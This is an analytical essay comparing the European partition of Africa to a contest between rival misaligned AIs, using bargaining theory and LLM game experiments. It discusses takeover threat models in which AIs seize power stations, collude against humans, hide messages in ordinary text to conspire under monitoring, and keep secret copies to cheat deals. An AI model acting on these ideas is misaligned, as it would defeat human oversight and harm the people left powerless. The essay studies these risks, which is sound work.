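For a long time, disease kept most Europeans out of Africa's interior. In *The White Man's Grave*, the historian Philip Curtin estimates that 30 to 70 percent of Europeans who arrived on the West African coast in the late eighteenth century died within a year. Quinine, a drug against malaria, greatly reduced the danger. In 1854 the crew of a British steamer took quinine while traveling up the Niger, and no European on board died.

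The historian Daniel Headrick argued in a 1979 article, summarised in *Imperialism and War Technology*, that the colonisers' technology deserves attention alongside their motives. River steamboats let Europeans travel deep inland, and new guns let small forces defeat large ones. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an army under the British general Herbert Kitchener killed about 10,000 men, many of them by machine-gun and artillery fire, and lost about 50.

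Technology made conquest cheap, but it doesn't fully explain the timing. Europeans had quinine and river steamers for about 30 years before the Scramble began. For most of that time Britain preferred to trade with African states without ruling them, which cost less. It changed this policy when other powers began claiming territory, because they might shut British merchants out. In July 1884 a British consul, Edward Hewett, arrived in Cameroon to sign treaties with local rulers and found that a German envoy had done so a few days earlier. The next year Britain declared a protectorate over what is now Botswana, largely to stop German South West Africa from linking up with the Transvaal, a republic of Dutch-speaking settlers.

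Cartwright notes in *Scramble for Africa* that powers sometimes took land only to keep a European rival from having it. An AI might seize a power station it had no use for, to keep it from a rival AI. Falling prices in Europe also made merchants press for new markets, and they pressed much harder because a rival who got there first could impose tariffs.

However, a strong power does not need rivals to carry out such a conquest. Britain took over most of India after it had beaten its main European competitor there. In Africa, competition probably explains the speed and extent of the conquest more than it explains why conquest was possible.

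### Rules for the claimants

Powers competing for land may fight each other. To reduce that risk, the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck hosted a conference in Berlin from November 1884 to February 1885. Fourteen countries took part, and no African ruler was invited. Michalopoulos and Papaioannou (2011), in *The Long-Run Effects of the Scramble for Africa*, describe three principles that came from the conference, none of which worked very well.

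| Principle | What it meant | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hinterland | A power that held a coast could also claim the land behind it | France once claimed Nigeria as the hinterland of Algeria |
| Effective possession | A claim had to rest on treaties with local rulers | Bismarck complained that such treaties were too easy to obtain |
| Effective occupation | A power had to control the land it claimed | Britain soon had this limited mostly to the coast |

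The delegates had hoped to restrain colonial expansion and limit it largely to trade. Cartwright argues that they sped it up instead, because a power now had to establish a presence in a territory to have others recognise its claim.

The powers were much better at keeping the peace among themselves. Michalopoulos and Papaioannou stress the powers' commitment not to go to war over any part of Africa. The Belgian king Leopold II, for example, obtained Katanga by giving up an area that France wanted. Katanga turned out to be the richest province of his Congo colony, and British imperialists such as Cecil Rhodes asked their government to acquire it. The government refused because it had already recognised Leopold's map. Leopold had made up for the land he gave France by taking other African land, much as B could make up for A's gains by taking from C in the hypothetical world with three electricity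 suppliers.

To keep the peace, the British and French governments also left bad borders in place. They often turned down their own officials in Africa who wanted to move a border that split an ethnic group. The British prime minister Lord Salisbury admitted that Europeans had been "giving away mountains and rivers and lakes to each other" without knowing exactly where they were.

People still live with the results. Michalopoulos and Papaioannou compared the homelands of ethnic groups that a border split with those of groups it left whole. Before colonisation, the two differed very little except in the size of their land and the amount of water on it, so the borders were close to a natural experiment. By the most cautious estimate, civil conflict between 1970 and 2005 was about 25% more intense in the split homelands, measured by casualties and duration. In the published version, Michalopoulos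 and Papaioannou (2016) add that neighbouring countries often sent their armies into these homelands, and that split groups often suffered discrimination by their own governments. The powers were trying to avoid fighting each other, and harmed the people on the border without intending to.

At first, few African leaders objected to the borders, partly because people could still cross them. The king of Ketu, whose Yoruba people lived on both sides of one border, said that it separated the English and the French, not the Yoruba. His view was reasonable at the time, but outsiders had already made a decision that his people would find very hard to reverse. Similarly, people might see little change in their daily lives when rival AIs settled who would control what.

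### Broken treaties and African armies

Many African rulers signed agreements whose written terms differed from what they thought they had agreed to. In 1888 Lobengula, king of the Ndebele in what is now Zimbabwe, granted mining rights to Cecil Rhodes's agents, who had promised him that no more than ten white men would come to dig. The written agreement left out that promise, and Rhodes used it to obtain a royal charter for a company that soon occupied the region.

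The next year Italy signed the Treaty of Wuchale with Menelik II, the emperor of Ethiopia. The Amharic version allowed Menelik to deal with other powers through Italy, but the Italian version required him to, and Italy told the rest of Europe that Ethiopia was its protectorate.

Europeans also relied on Africans to do much of the fighting. About two thirds of Kitchener's roughly 25,000 men at Omdurman were Egyptian or Sudanese, and France conquered most of its West African territory with soldiers it had recruited there. Some of these soldiers joined for the pay, and others had no choice. Some rulers also helped a European power because they were more afraid of a neighbour. The kingdom of Sikasso, in today's Mali, sided with France against Samori Touré, a neighbouring ruler who had besieged its capital. France captured Sikasso in May 1898, a few months before it captured Samori.

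These rulers made an understandable choice, because they knew the danger of a hostile neighbour well and nobody could be sure how far the French would go. The governments that take in Agent-4 in Veld's story make a similar choice, because they fear the United States more than they fear the AI.

### Why Menelik won and Samori lost

Several African rulers tried to use one European power against another. Menelik of Ethiopia was the most successful. Italy had supplied him with rifles while seeking his support, and after he renounced the Treaty of Wuchale he obtained more from France and Russia, many of them through the French port of Djibouti. On 1 March 1896, near Adwa, around 100,000 Ethiopians, most of them with firearms, defeated an Italian army of about 17,000. Roughly 6,000 men on the Italian side died. In October Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence.

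Samori had built a large state in what is now Guinea, Mali and Ivory Coast, and he fought the French on and off from 1882 to 1898. He bought modern rifles through Freetown, in British Sierra Leone, and his blacksmiths learned to copy them. In the 1880s he offered to put his state under British protection, but Britain refused. In 1889 Britain and France agreed on a border that left him on the French side, and the next year the European powers agreed to restrict the sale of modern guns across most of Africa.

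French troops then cut Samori's route to Freetown. He moved his state hundreds of kilometres to the east and burned the crops behind him so that the French could not live off the land. This gave him several more years, but he had to conquer new subjects as he went, and he sold captives to pay for horses and weapons, which made him more enemies.

Menelik had some advantages unrelated to diplomacy. He ruled more people than Samori, his country was mountainous, and his opponent, Italy, was the weakest of the great powers. The Italian general attacked with poor maps, and his columns lost touch with each other. But the two rulers' foreign suppliers also had different interests. France wanted to weaken Italy, which was an ally of Germany, so it gained from a strong Ethiopia. Britain could have gained something from a strong Samori, but it gained more from a settlement with France. Playing European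 rivals off against each other worked only while one of them gained more from an African state's independence than from a deal with the other.

Menelik's victory did not protect Ethiopia for good either. In 1906 Britain, France and Italy signed a treaty without Menelik that set out their areas of interest in Ethiopia. Italy invaded again in 1935, this time with aircraft and poison gas. Britain and France agreed only to weak sanctions because they wanted Italy's support against Germany. Italy occupied the country until 1941.

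Other rulers could at most influence who would govern them. In 1895 three Tswana chiefs from what is now Botswana travelled to Britain to oppose a plan to hand their land to Rhodes's company. They thought the British government would interfere with them less. They won support from missionary societies and the public, and the government kept most of the land under its own rule. People caught between rival AIs might likewise be able to influence which one controlled their region, and that could matter a great deal even if they had no chance of controlling the region themselves.

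### Fashoda and 1914

The rivals came closest to war over Africa at Fashoda, a fort on the upper Nile. In July 1898 the French officer Jean-Baptiste Marchand reached it with about 150 men, most of them African soldiers, after travelling for about two years from the Atlantic coast. France hoped to challenge British control of the Nile. In September Kitchener arrived from Omdurman with gunboats and a much larger force.

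The two officers stayed polite and left the decision to their governments. Newspapers on both sides called for war, but France had the weaker navy and was more worried about Germany. In November it ordered Marchand to leave. By March 1899 the two governments had agreed on a boundary between their territories, and in 1904 France accepted British control of Egypt in return for a free hand in Morocco. Marchand had signed a treaty with the ruler of the Shilluk, the people who lived around Fashoda, but it had no effect on the settlement.

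From the Berlin Conference to 1914, no two European powers went to war over African land. The First World War began in the Balkans, and colonial rivalry was at most one of its causes, but the fighting spread to Africa within days. Britain recruited about a million African porters for its campaign in German East Africa, and roughly 100,000 of them died, mainly from disease and exhaustion. After the war, the victors divided Germany's colonies among themselves.

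The European powers could partition Africa more easily because they were at peace with each other, and the partition survived when they later went to war. No single power had to defeat the others for the partition to happen, and none came to dominate the rest as a result, although some other systems of rival states have ended in one empire.

### How writers on AI use colonial history

Few writers on AI discuss the Scramble for Africa, and some of these leave out the rivalry between the European states. James Miller's essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* includes the Scramble in a long list of historical parallels. The essay describes how the European states negotiated the division of Africa among themselves, but then compares them to a single misaligned superintelligence that divides up the world's resources.

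Writers more often choose the Americas, as Alexander did with Cortés. E-International Relations' *The Silicon Conquistadors* quotes a 2024 book by Henry Kissinger and others that compares the arrival of AI to the landing of the conquistadors. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) summarises separate work on "data colonialism" that does cover Africa, but that work is about companies that extract data and sell technology with foreign values built in, rather than AIs with goals of their own.

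Kokotajlo comes closest to the argument about rivals in a 2020 essay on three conquerors. He was astonished that they succeeded while fighting their own side. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish army that came to arrest him, and Pizarro fought a civil war against other Spaniards in the middle of conquering Peru. Kokotajlo concluded that AIs should be able to conquer the world even while competing fiercely with each other.

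Critics of the essay replied that much of the conquerors' success was due to smallpox. Africa is a better test in this respect, because disease there had mostly held Europeans back. The test is still imperfect, because a cattle plague, probably brought in with imported animals, killed most of the herds in much of eastern Africa around 1890 and caused a terrible famine in Ethiopia. Even so, Menelik won at Adwa only a few years later.

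Kokotajlo has also used the partition of Africa in an argument with Robin Hanson. Hanson compares living among far more capable robots to retiring in a foreign country. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* quotes his suggestion that people could have a long and prosperous future if the robots kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves. Kokotajlo answers that Europeans fought each other constantly and still divided up other continents more or less peacefully. Colonised people who had counted on sharing in the laws that kept the peace between Europeans would have been disastrously wrong.

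The Berlin Conference supports Kokotajlo, since its rules protected claimants from each other and treated Africans as part of what was being claimed. Ethiopia offers Hanson limited support. After Adwa, European governments sent Ethiopia diplomats and signed treaties with it, and for almost 40 years none of them invaded. Ethiopia also took a share of the Somali lands during the partition. But it gained this standing by winning a battle, so Hanson's retirees might first have to show that they could do the robots serious harm.

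### Where the comparison breaks down

Colonisers needed Africans as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. This led to forced labour and, in Leopold's Congo, to an enormous number of deaths, but it also gave colonisers a reason to keep people alive. In 1904 the German general Lothar von Trotha ordered the extermination of the Herero, who had rebelled in South West Africa. Theodor Leutwein, the colony's governor, objected, partly because the colony needed them as workers. Trotha went ahead, and most of the Herero died. The need for labour was weak protection even then, and people could hardly rely on it once AIs had capable robots.

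Michalopoulos and Papaioannou note that 40 African countries had gained independence by the end of 1966. Two world wars had weakened the colonial powers, and the colonised, who vastly outnumbered the officials who governed them, could strike, refuse to pay taxes or take up arms. Africa is therefore an example of people losing control to a group of rivals, but not of losing it permanently. Strikes would not, however, harm an AI that needed no workers.

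Some Europeans also took the Africans' side. A campaign in Britain and the United States against the atrocities in the Congo helped force Leopold to give up his personal rule there in 1908. If the copies of a misaligned AI all shared its goal, there might be no such dissenters among them.

Speed would also make the AI case worse. Menelik used the almost seven years between the Treaty of Wuchale and Adwa to buy weapons and gather allies. In a contest that lasted days or months, people would have almost no time to do either. They might also be unable to arm themselves with their opponents' best weapons, because an AI with its own goals, unlike a rifle, may not work for whoever has it.

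Other differences favour people. African rulers had no control over the factories that made Europe's guns, whereas misaligned AIs would begin in data centres that people own, power and can shut down. It is as if the French army had depended on Samori for its food and ammunition. Developers can also test and retrain their AIs, and some of the AIs might be on people's side, as Elara-3 is in Veld's story. People would have to use these large advantages early, because they would shrink as AIs took over the power stations and factories.

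The outcome is less clear if AIs lack Europe's shared culture of diplomacy. European governments had long experience of making treaties with each other and expected to go on dealing with each other for decades, which helped them divide Africa without going to war with each other. AIs that trusted each other less might fight more, which could leave people in the position of the East African porters. But they might also find it harder to agree on a partition, which could give people some time.

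Africa is also a case in which the weaker side did particularly badly. Elsewhere, rivalry has sometimes helped weaker states survive. Siam, now Thailand, lost territory but stayed independent, partly because Britain and France wanted a buffer between British Burma and French Indochina. In the 1890s the great powers competed for ports and railway rights in China but did not divide the whole country into colonies, partly because several of them wanted to trade everywhere in it. A buffer is useful to rivals that would otherwise share a border, but AIs with copies running in data centres all over the world might have no such border.

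## Would the AIs fight or strike deals with each other?

The European powers divided Africa without going to war with each other over it, partly because such a war would have cost them more than most of the land was worth. Rival AIs could avoid similar losses by making a deal. Political scientists have studied why states often fail to reach such deals, and some of the reasons apply even more strongly to AIs.

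### Why some deal is better than war

Suppose AIs A and B both want a stock of chips worth 100. If they fought, A would win 60% of the time, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 10 in the fighting. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than fighting.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, shows that this holds very generally. If A wins with probability p, and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B as shares of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between

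p − c_A and p + c_B

This gap, called the bargaining range, is as wide as the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so the more destructive a war would be, the more deals both sides would prefer to it.

This works even if the AIs dislike each other, as long as they don't prefer a gamble to a sure thing, so that half the prize for certain is at least as good to them as a coin flip for all of it. An explanation of a war between rational opponents therefore has to show what kept them from reaching a deal, as well as what each had to gain. The obstacles Fearon considers are hidden information, promises that nobody can enforce, and prizes that the rivals cannot divide.

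### Hidden strength

If A believes it would win 80% of the time, it will demand at least 70. If B believes A would win only 40% of the time, B will demand at least 50. Their demands add up to at least 120, but there is only 100 to share.

Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, so they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were about even, and he had better information about both armies. But the Japanese could not correct the Russians' mistake, because the Russians would have expected them to exaggerate, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

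A side that knows it is uncertain about its rival's strength may still choose to risk war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains that a more generous offer is more likely to keep the peace but leaves less for the side making it. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and war would cost each of them 10. B thinks there is a 75% chance that A would win a war 60% of the time, and a 25% chance that A is stronger and would win 80% of the time. If B offers 70, A accepts either way and B keeps 30. If B offers 50, only the weaker A accepts. B then has a 75% chance of keeping 50 and a 25% chance of a war from which it can expect 10, for an average of 40. B therefore does better with the low offer, despite the risk of war.

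Superhuman AIs should be better than generals at predicting who would win a war. But they would have no earlier wars between AIs to learn from, and a rival's strength might double within weeks. Many of their weapons, like Japan's plan, could also become less effective once revealed. For example, if an AI described a flaw in its rival's software to prove that it could break in, the rival could fix the flaw.

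Greater intelligence would not remove the incentive to bluff either. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had people and language models play the same trading game. People and GPT-4o did about equally well, using very different strategies. They point out that when players have private information, as in this game, no set of rules can both make honesty the best strategy and guarantee an efficient deal. AIs could escape this problem only by inspecting each other's internals to check their claims. They would then have much less trouble with hidden information than states do, though they might have more until they gained that ability.

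### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon compares states to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each prefers peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because neither can bind itself to keep it later. The threat of retaliation does not help, because the gunslinger who is shot would be dead and unable to retaliate.

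Suppose A and B are competing for a prize worth 100 points, and each would lose 10 points by fighting. A wins 75% of the time if it strikes first and 45% of the time if B does. Striking first is then worth 75 − 10 = 65 points to A and 55 − 10 = 45 to B, so keeping both of them peaceful would take 110 points, which is more than the prize is worth. Fearon shows that peace breaks down like this once the advantage of striking first (here 30 points) is greater than the two sides' combined losses from fighting (here 20). He doubts that this alone has caused many wars. Even the European leaders of July 1914, who believed strongly in striking first, had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. AIs with new weapons would have no experience of living in peace with them to reassure them.

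Rapid growth in one AI's strength can also prevent a deal. Suppose the chips yield 100 this month and 100 next month, and whoever wins a war keeps everything from then on. A has a 20% chance of winning now but will have a 90% chance next month. If B attacks now, it can expect 80% of 200, minus the 10 it loses by fighting, which is 150. If B waits, A can give it at most 100 this month. A would have no reason to give it anything next month, because B could then expect only 10% of 100 from a war, minus the same 10, which is zero. B therefore attacks now, because 150 is more than the 100 it could get by waiting.

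Both would be better off if A let B have the 100 now and 55 next month. A might sincerely promise this, but once it was strong it would have no reason to give B the 55. If A's chance rose only to 30%, B could still insist on 60 next month, so it would gain more by waiting than by attacking. In Fearon's account, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if its rival would never attack.

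Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power cause all of these failures, including those where a concession makes a rival stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, largely because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. The strongest reason to expect AIs to fight is that the balance of power between them could shift within weeks in a fast takeoff, whereas the balance between states usually shifts over years.

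A growing AI could reduce the danger by sharing its growth, for instance by handing over half of its new chips in small batches, so that no single transfer changed the balance much. A better algorithm would be harder to split. Fearon notes that European powers had a similar custom of "compensation", under which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. As in Africa, the compensation could be taken from people outside the deal.

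Peace also uses up resources if both sides have to stay armed. Powell argues that a state may prefer to fight once if deterring its rival forever would use up more. If A and B each spent 2 a year guarding against each other, then after five years they would have spent more than they would have lost in the war. An AI that planned for centuries would have more reason than most governments to care about this long-term spending.

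### Prizes that can't be divided

An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and one that wants to fill it with pencils could easily divide it between them. If twice as many paperclips are twice as good to the first AI, it values half the universe as much as a 50% chance of getting all of it, and dividing the universe also avoids the losses of a war. Titotal assumes instead that misaligned AIs are mortal enemies, because two AIs with such different goals cannot share the universe.

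Some prizes can't be divided, such as the Spanish throne that France and Prussia quarrelled over in 1870. Fearon replies that rivals can pay each other or draw lots instead of fighting, as Mafia families have apparently done with construction contracts. If the prize is worth 100 to each side, a lottery that A wins 60% of the time is worth 60 to A and 40 to B. That is 10 more for each than a war with the same odds, because they avoid the damage of fighting. Powell concludes that indivisibility is another commitment problem, because the difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result.

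AIs should find it easier than states to divide what they are competing for, since they have no voters who would be outraged at giving up territory. The exception is an AI that wants supremacy for its own sake, because two AIs cannot both be supreme.

### The case for an alliance against people

If the AIs are misaligned with each other as well as with humans, people could try to exploit their conflicts by setting them to watch one another and rewarding any that reported a plot. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, argues that the AIs would instead side together against people, mainly because powerful parties can negotiate with each other faster and more precisely than they can with weak ones.

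He imagines a tribe whose land two hostile industrial nations want. A member of the tribe offers to lead one nation's rivals into a trap in return for that nation's protection. The nation is tempted, but its diplomats meet the enemy many times before they next see him, and they hint at his offer to gain an advantage in other talks. The enemy works out what is happening and makes a better offer, and the two nations reach an agreement at the tribe's expense. Samori lost in a similar way, when Britain found a settlement with France more useful than dealing with him.

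Ruthenis also suggests ways superhuman AIs could conspire while people were watching. They could hide messages in ordinary text. They might even reason so similarly that each could predict the other's choices and keep to a deal they had never discussed. People could not take part in such deals unless an AI helped them, and that AI would then have to share the gains with one more party.

The argument that AIs would bargain rather than fight is most convincing for AIs that are far more capable than people and have time to think about each other. Developers could make a conspiracy harder by giving each copy of an AI one short task, such as planning five minutes of a patient's care, and then clearing its memory. The AIs may also differ in how misaligned they are. One reader replied to Ruthenis that partly aligned AIs would probably form a coalition around the values they share with people, and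 that the other AIs would have to oppose it. Such a coalition would give people powerful allies, but it might also lead to war among the AIs.

### The case for striking first

Titotal uses a payoff table to explain why alliances among AIs would break down. Two AIs could build strength together, defeat humanity, and then fight each other for the world. The table shows each AI's percent chance of final victory, with A's first.

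| | B waits | B strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 50 : 50 | 10 : 51 |
| A strikes first | 51 : 10 | 20 : 20 |

If B waits, A gets 51 by striking and 50 by waiting. If B strikes, A gets 20 by striking and 10 by waiting. A should strike either way, and so should B, so both end up with 20 when they could have had 50 by waiting.

The numbers are only illustrative, and an AI gains just one point by striking a partner that waits. If some penalty cut the payoff for doing so from 51 to 49, two AIs that trusted each other enough would both wait. But A loses so much if it waits while B strikes that it should wait only if it is more than 91% sure that B will wait too.

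*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested language models in a game with the same order of payoffs. In each of up to ten rounds, agents chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played 320 games.

| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% |
| Three agents | 81% |
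| Two agents that know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two agents that can send messages | 43% |

Adding a third agent makes war more likely even if no agent becomes more aggressive, because one more agent might attack. But the share of agents that joined in an attack also rose, from about 49% to 62%. The models differed widely. Anthropic's Sonnet never started a war in the basic two-agent game, while GPT-5 ended up at war in 96% of its games across all versions.

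In the version with messages, 33 of the 34 wars began in the first round, before the agents could read each other's messages. Most of the improvement therefore came from agents expecting to be able to talk. Cases in which both agents attacked at once fell from 27 in the basic game to 7, while one-sided attacks went from 25 to 27. The chance to talk seems to have calmed agents that were afraid, but it did not protect a peaceful agent from one that was determined to attack.

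A more elaborate experiment produced even less compromise. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crises. Each turn, both sides announced what they would do and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model ever chose any of the eight options that gave something up to the other side, even when it was losing.

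The models did what they announced about 70% of the time. Claude did so in 84% of low-stakes turns, but once the crisis turned nuclear, it usually went further than announced. A record of keeping small promises may therefore be poor evidence that an AI will keep a large one. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In a fast contest, weaker AIs would face something like a deadline, because they would have to act before the leader was ready.

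The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. The models were also playing a role in a game that somebody had to win, which may have made concessions seem pointless. These results are a reason to doubt that AIs would compromise by default, but weak evidence about what an AI would do if its own survival were at stake.

### Contracts between AIs

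Language models cooperate much more when something enforces their agreements. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six models in four games that reward cheating. All six consistently cheated when they played a game once with no way to make a deal. In one game, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. If the players sign a contract that makes any cheater give the other player 2 points, cheating a cooperative partner earns only 1 point, so cooperating becomes the better choice.

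Mediators and contracts of this kind were among the most effective remedies. Players could hand over their decisions to a mediator, which could choose to cooperate only if the other player had also handed over theirs. Repeated play helped much less when the agents kept changing partners.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) let agents write their own contracts. Two agents had to cross a board of red and blue squares, but each had chips for only one colour, so they often needed each other's help. Without contracts, they could promise to spend chips on each other's later moves. They failed to keep 32% of these promises on average, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The failure rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model.

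When the software enforced a precise contract, the agents' joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. Contracts in ordinary language could make the agents do worse than having no contract. On boards where each agent needed the other, both reached the goal in 46% of games with ordinary-language contracts, compared with 61% without any contract and 79% with precise contracts. Agents with an ordinary-language contract seemed to rely on it too much and made fewer of the other trades they needed.

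In both experiments, the researchers' software did the enforcing, but rival AIs would have to create an enforcer themselves. Titotal points out that the obvious candidate, a third AI, would have its own reasons to destroy the other two.

### Merged goals and hidden copies

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects superhuman AIs to strike a deal instead of fighting. They would read each other's code, agree on terms that gave each at least as much as it could expect from a conflict, and merge into one AI with a shared goal. The merged AI would have no reason to break the deal, because keeping it would serve that goal.

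The AIs would have to write the shared goal carefully. Suppose A wants staples, B wants paperclips, and they agree to weight their goals 60 to 40. An AI that maximised 0.6 × staples + 0.4 × paperclips would make only staples, leaving B with nothing, because each ton of steel would add more to the total as staples. If it maximised staples^0.6 × paperclips^0.4 instead, it would use 60% of the steel for staples and 40% for paperclips.

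Verifying each other's intentions is a bigger obstacle to a deal. Today's AIs consist of enormous arrays of numbers, and even their developers cannot reliably read goals from them. Ruthenis assumes that superintelligences will have solved this problem for themselves, but AIs might be able to seize power stations well before then. The danger of war between AIs is probably greatest in that interval, when they are strong enough to attack each other but cannot yet check each other's intentions.

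Even if B could read A's code perfectly, it couldn't be sure that A would keep a deal. A could show B an honest copy of itself and keep another copy, with its old goal, in a data centre that B doesn't know about. B would have to establish that no such copy exists anywhere. If a search finds any given copy 90% of the time and A hides ten copies, B is almost certain to find at least one and catch A cheating, but it has only about a 35% chance of finding them all.

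Chips would be easier to track. A copy stored on a disk can do nothing until it has hardware to run on, and large data centres use too much electricity to hide easily. The AIs could agree to inspect every large site, or build an enforcer that ran on most of the world's chips, like Consensus-1 in Veld's story. Either arrangement would take time to set up, and whichever AI was growing fastest would gain from the delay.

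### Are they still several agents?

If the AIs made a deal that held, they might no longer count as rivals. An enforcer that could stop any of them from breaking it would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even if the AIs kept different goals and territories. If each kept its own weapons and honoured the deal only because it had nothing to gain by breaking it, they would still be separate agents. A useful test is whether any of them could leave the deal. The American states joined a union by agreement, and a civil war settled that they could not leave it.

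Humans could lose out whether the AIs fight or make deals. In bargaining theory, what each side can insist on depends on what it could get by fighting. If people had a 5% chance of winning a war over the prize of 100 and would lose 10 by fighting, they would end up 5 worse off on average, so they would do better to accept nothing. A and B could then divide everything between themselves, and they would not have to give people any of the 20 they saved by not fighting each other.

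A merger could exclude people more permanently than a deal between separate AIs. Separate AIs might renegotiate as their strength changed, and one might later find people useful. A merged AI would pursue the goal A and B had given it, and if neither had cared about people, it would have no reason to include them later. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog called Consensus-1 the "heat-death of Human Agency", even though in that story governments had signed the treaty it enforced.

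## Would rival AIs have reason to leave humans any power?

People who would lose any war have no bargaining power over things that already exist, such as a stock of chips. But an AI might also want things it can't get by winning a war, such as next year's copper or the skills of a chip engineer. If several AIs wanted these things, they might outbid each other for people's cooperation, or at least treat people well enough to keep them working. This possibility is probably the most serious objection to the idea that a contest between AIs would leave people powerless.

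### When robbing people doesn't pay

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson imagines a superintelligent AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, so the AI has to buy or steal it. Thompson works through four cases, each worse for people than the last.

In the first case, people can still punish the AI, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity. The AI would rather steal than buy, unless it would be punished for stealing. People will punish it only if doing so costs them less than the theft does. If a theft costs them $10 million and punishing the AI costs $4 million, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc. If punishing the AI costs $15 million, it expects no punishment and steals the zinc.

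In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control the neighbouring areas. If the AI takes everything, people can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. Suppose taking everything brings the AI 100 this year but only 20 in each later year, because people have left. Taking a smaller share, which Thompson calls skimming, brings it 60 every year. Stealing therefore gains the AI an extra 40 now and loses it 40 in every later year. If it values each year's gains half as much as the previous year's, the later losses are worth

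40 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 40

and exactly cancel the gain. A more patient AI skims. In general, if stealing brings S now and s in each later year, and skimming brings T every year, the AI skims when it values each year's gains at least (S − T) / (S − s) times as much as the previous year's.

In the third case, one AI has no rivals and people have nowhere to go. The AI still has a reason to leave them something, because people who lose everything have little reason to keep producing. Thompson calls moderate taking in this case taxation, and the same formula gives the level of patience it requires. He expects a superintelligence to be very patient, since it has no natural lifespan. He also warns that training AIs to care only about the short term could backfire by making them more likely to rob people.

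In the fourth case, the AI has no long-term stake in people and only one chance to take from them. People respond by producing just enough zinc for themselves, so if the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance. Suppose the zinc is worth 50 to the AI after payment, and the AI could gain 40 by ignoring people and spending its time elsewhere. It will pay if it values zinc delivered later at least 80% as much as zinc delivered now. Thompson adapts this case from the economist Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

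| Case | What protects people | A patient AI | An impatient AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can punish the AI cheaply enough | The threat of punishment | Buys | Buys |
| The AI has rivals | Moving production to a rival | Skims | Takes everything, and people leave |
| The AI has no rivals | The AI's interest in future output | Taxes | Takes everything, and output falls |
| The AI has one chance to take | Producing only for themselves | Pays in advance | Ignores people |

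Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI cares little about the future.

### What a contest would change

Rivalry gives people somewhere to flee, but as in the fish war, an AI that fears being destroyed has less reason to hold back. In the example above, a yearly risk of destruction above 50% would make even the most patient AI take everything. Peace would give the AIs more reason to be patient, but they could also agree not to accept each other's refugees. Thompson accepts that collusion would leave people as trapped as under a single AI. Competition therefore protects people best when the AIs are secure enough to plan ahead but still unwilling to cooperate against people.

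The AI in Thompson's model also cares only about how much zinc it gets, not how much its rivals get. In a contest, an engineer who flees to a rival makes that rival stronger, so the AI she is leaving might close the border, or kill her to keep her from working for the other side. The more useful people are to one AI, the more its enemies gain by taking them away, so being useful could be dangerous.

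By refusing to produce, people can withhold only what they have not yet made. The power stations and chips that AIs would fight over in the first weeks already exist, and an AI can take them without anyone's cooperation.

Thompson uses the theory of comparative advantage to explain why a superintelligence would want human labour. Even if an AI could mine zinc better than people, it might do better to leave the mining to them and use its computing power to design spacecraft. Eliezer Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that the theory assumes the workers exist. Horses lost their jobs when cars arrived because their work was not always worth the hay they ate. *On comparative advantage and AGI* likewise points out that the theory shows who should do which task, but not whether the pay is enough to live on.

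Suppose a farming family does work worth $20,000 a year to an AI, and the family's land would be worth $50,000 a year to the AI as a site for solar panels. The AI gains by taking the land, even if the family does the work more cheaply than any machine. It would leave the family the land only if it needed their work more than the land, or if taking the land would provoke too much resistance.

Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people. It would have little reason to rob them, but its pollution could still harm them greatly. He suggests that people could pay it to pollute less, but it's hard to see what they could pay with unless they owned something the AI wanted and could not take.

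### Would some of the AIs be on people's side?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a different reason to prefer several AIs. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. If one AI defeats all the others, the winner has a 10% chance of being aligned. If many AIs survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned, so people will almost certainly have some powerful advocates.

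On average, aligned AIs hold a tenth of the power whether there is one AI or many. With one AI, people get either all of it or none, while with many they are nearly sure of a small share. The small share is better if it is enough to protect them, which it might be, since people need very little compared with what AIs could find in space. In Veld's story, one aligned AI among three was enough to keep Earth for people. But if nine misaligned AIs could agree to divide everything among themselves, the one aligned AI might be unable to protect anyone.

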